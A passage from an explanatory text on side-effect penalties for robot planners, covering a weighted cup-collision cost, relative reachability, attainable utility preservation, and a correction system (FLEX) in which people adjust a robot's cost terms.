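With λ = 0.5, the cup that adds 4 to the whole-image cost adds 2 here. Going round the cup has a cost of 0, hitting it has a cost of 2, and doing nothing has a cost of 4. The planner goes round the cup if it can, but hits it if that is the only way to deliver the block. It would leave the block where it is rather than hit the cup only if λ were greater than 1. Whoever sets λ therefore has to decide how much the cup is worth compared with the task.

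This term can also penalise useful or harmless changes, such as moving IKER's shoe box out of the way or nudging the other drawers in the *CriticHack* task. Relative reachability, which Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues proposed in 2018, instead penalises an agent for making other states harder to reach. The penalty is small for pushing a box aside, since the robot can push it back, and larger for breaking a cup it can't repair. Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals.

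Neither method needs a list of fragile objects. A robot working from images would still need to estimate which states or goals it could reach, perhaps with a temporal distance. That estimate could again depend too much on its arm. Designers would also have to decide how much each lost state or goal counts, since a ruined laptop matters more than a crumpled napkin even if the robot can restore neither.

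Corrections can restore a missing cost term without adding a general penalty. When FLEX widens "laptop" to "electronics", it also protects a phone that nobody has mentioned. But when it removes the bowl, later plans aren't penalized for hitting it until a person notices the problem and corrects the robot again. Participants in FLEX's study watched simulated movements, so they could make such corrections before a real robot broke anything.
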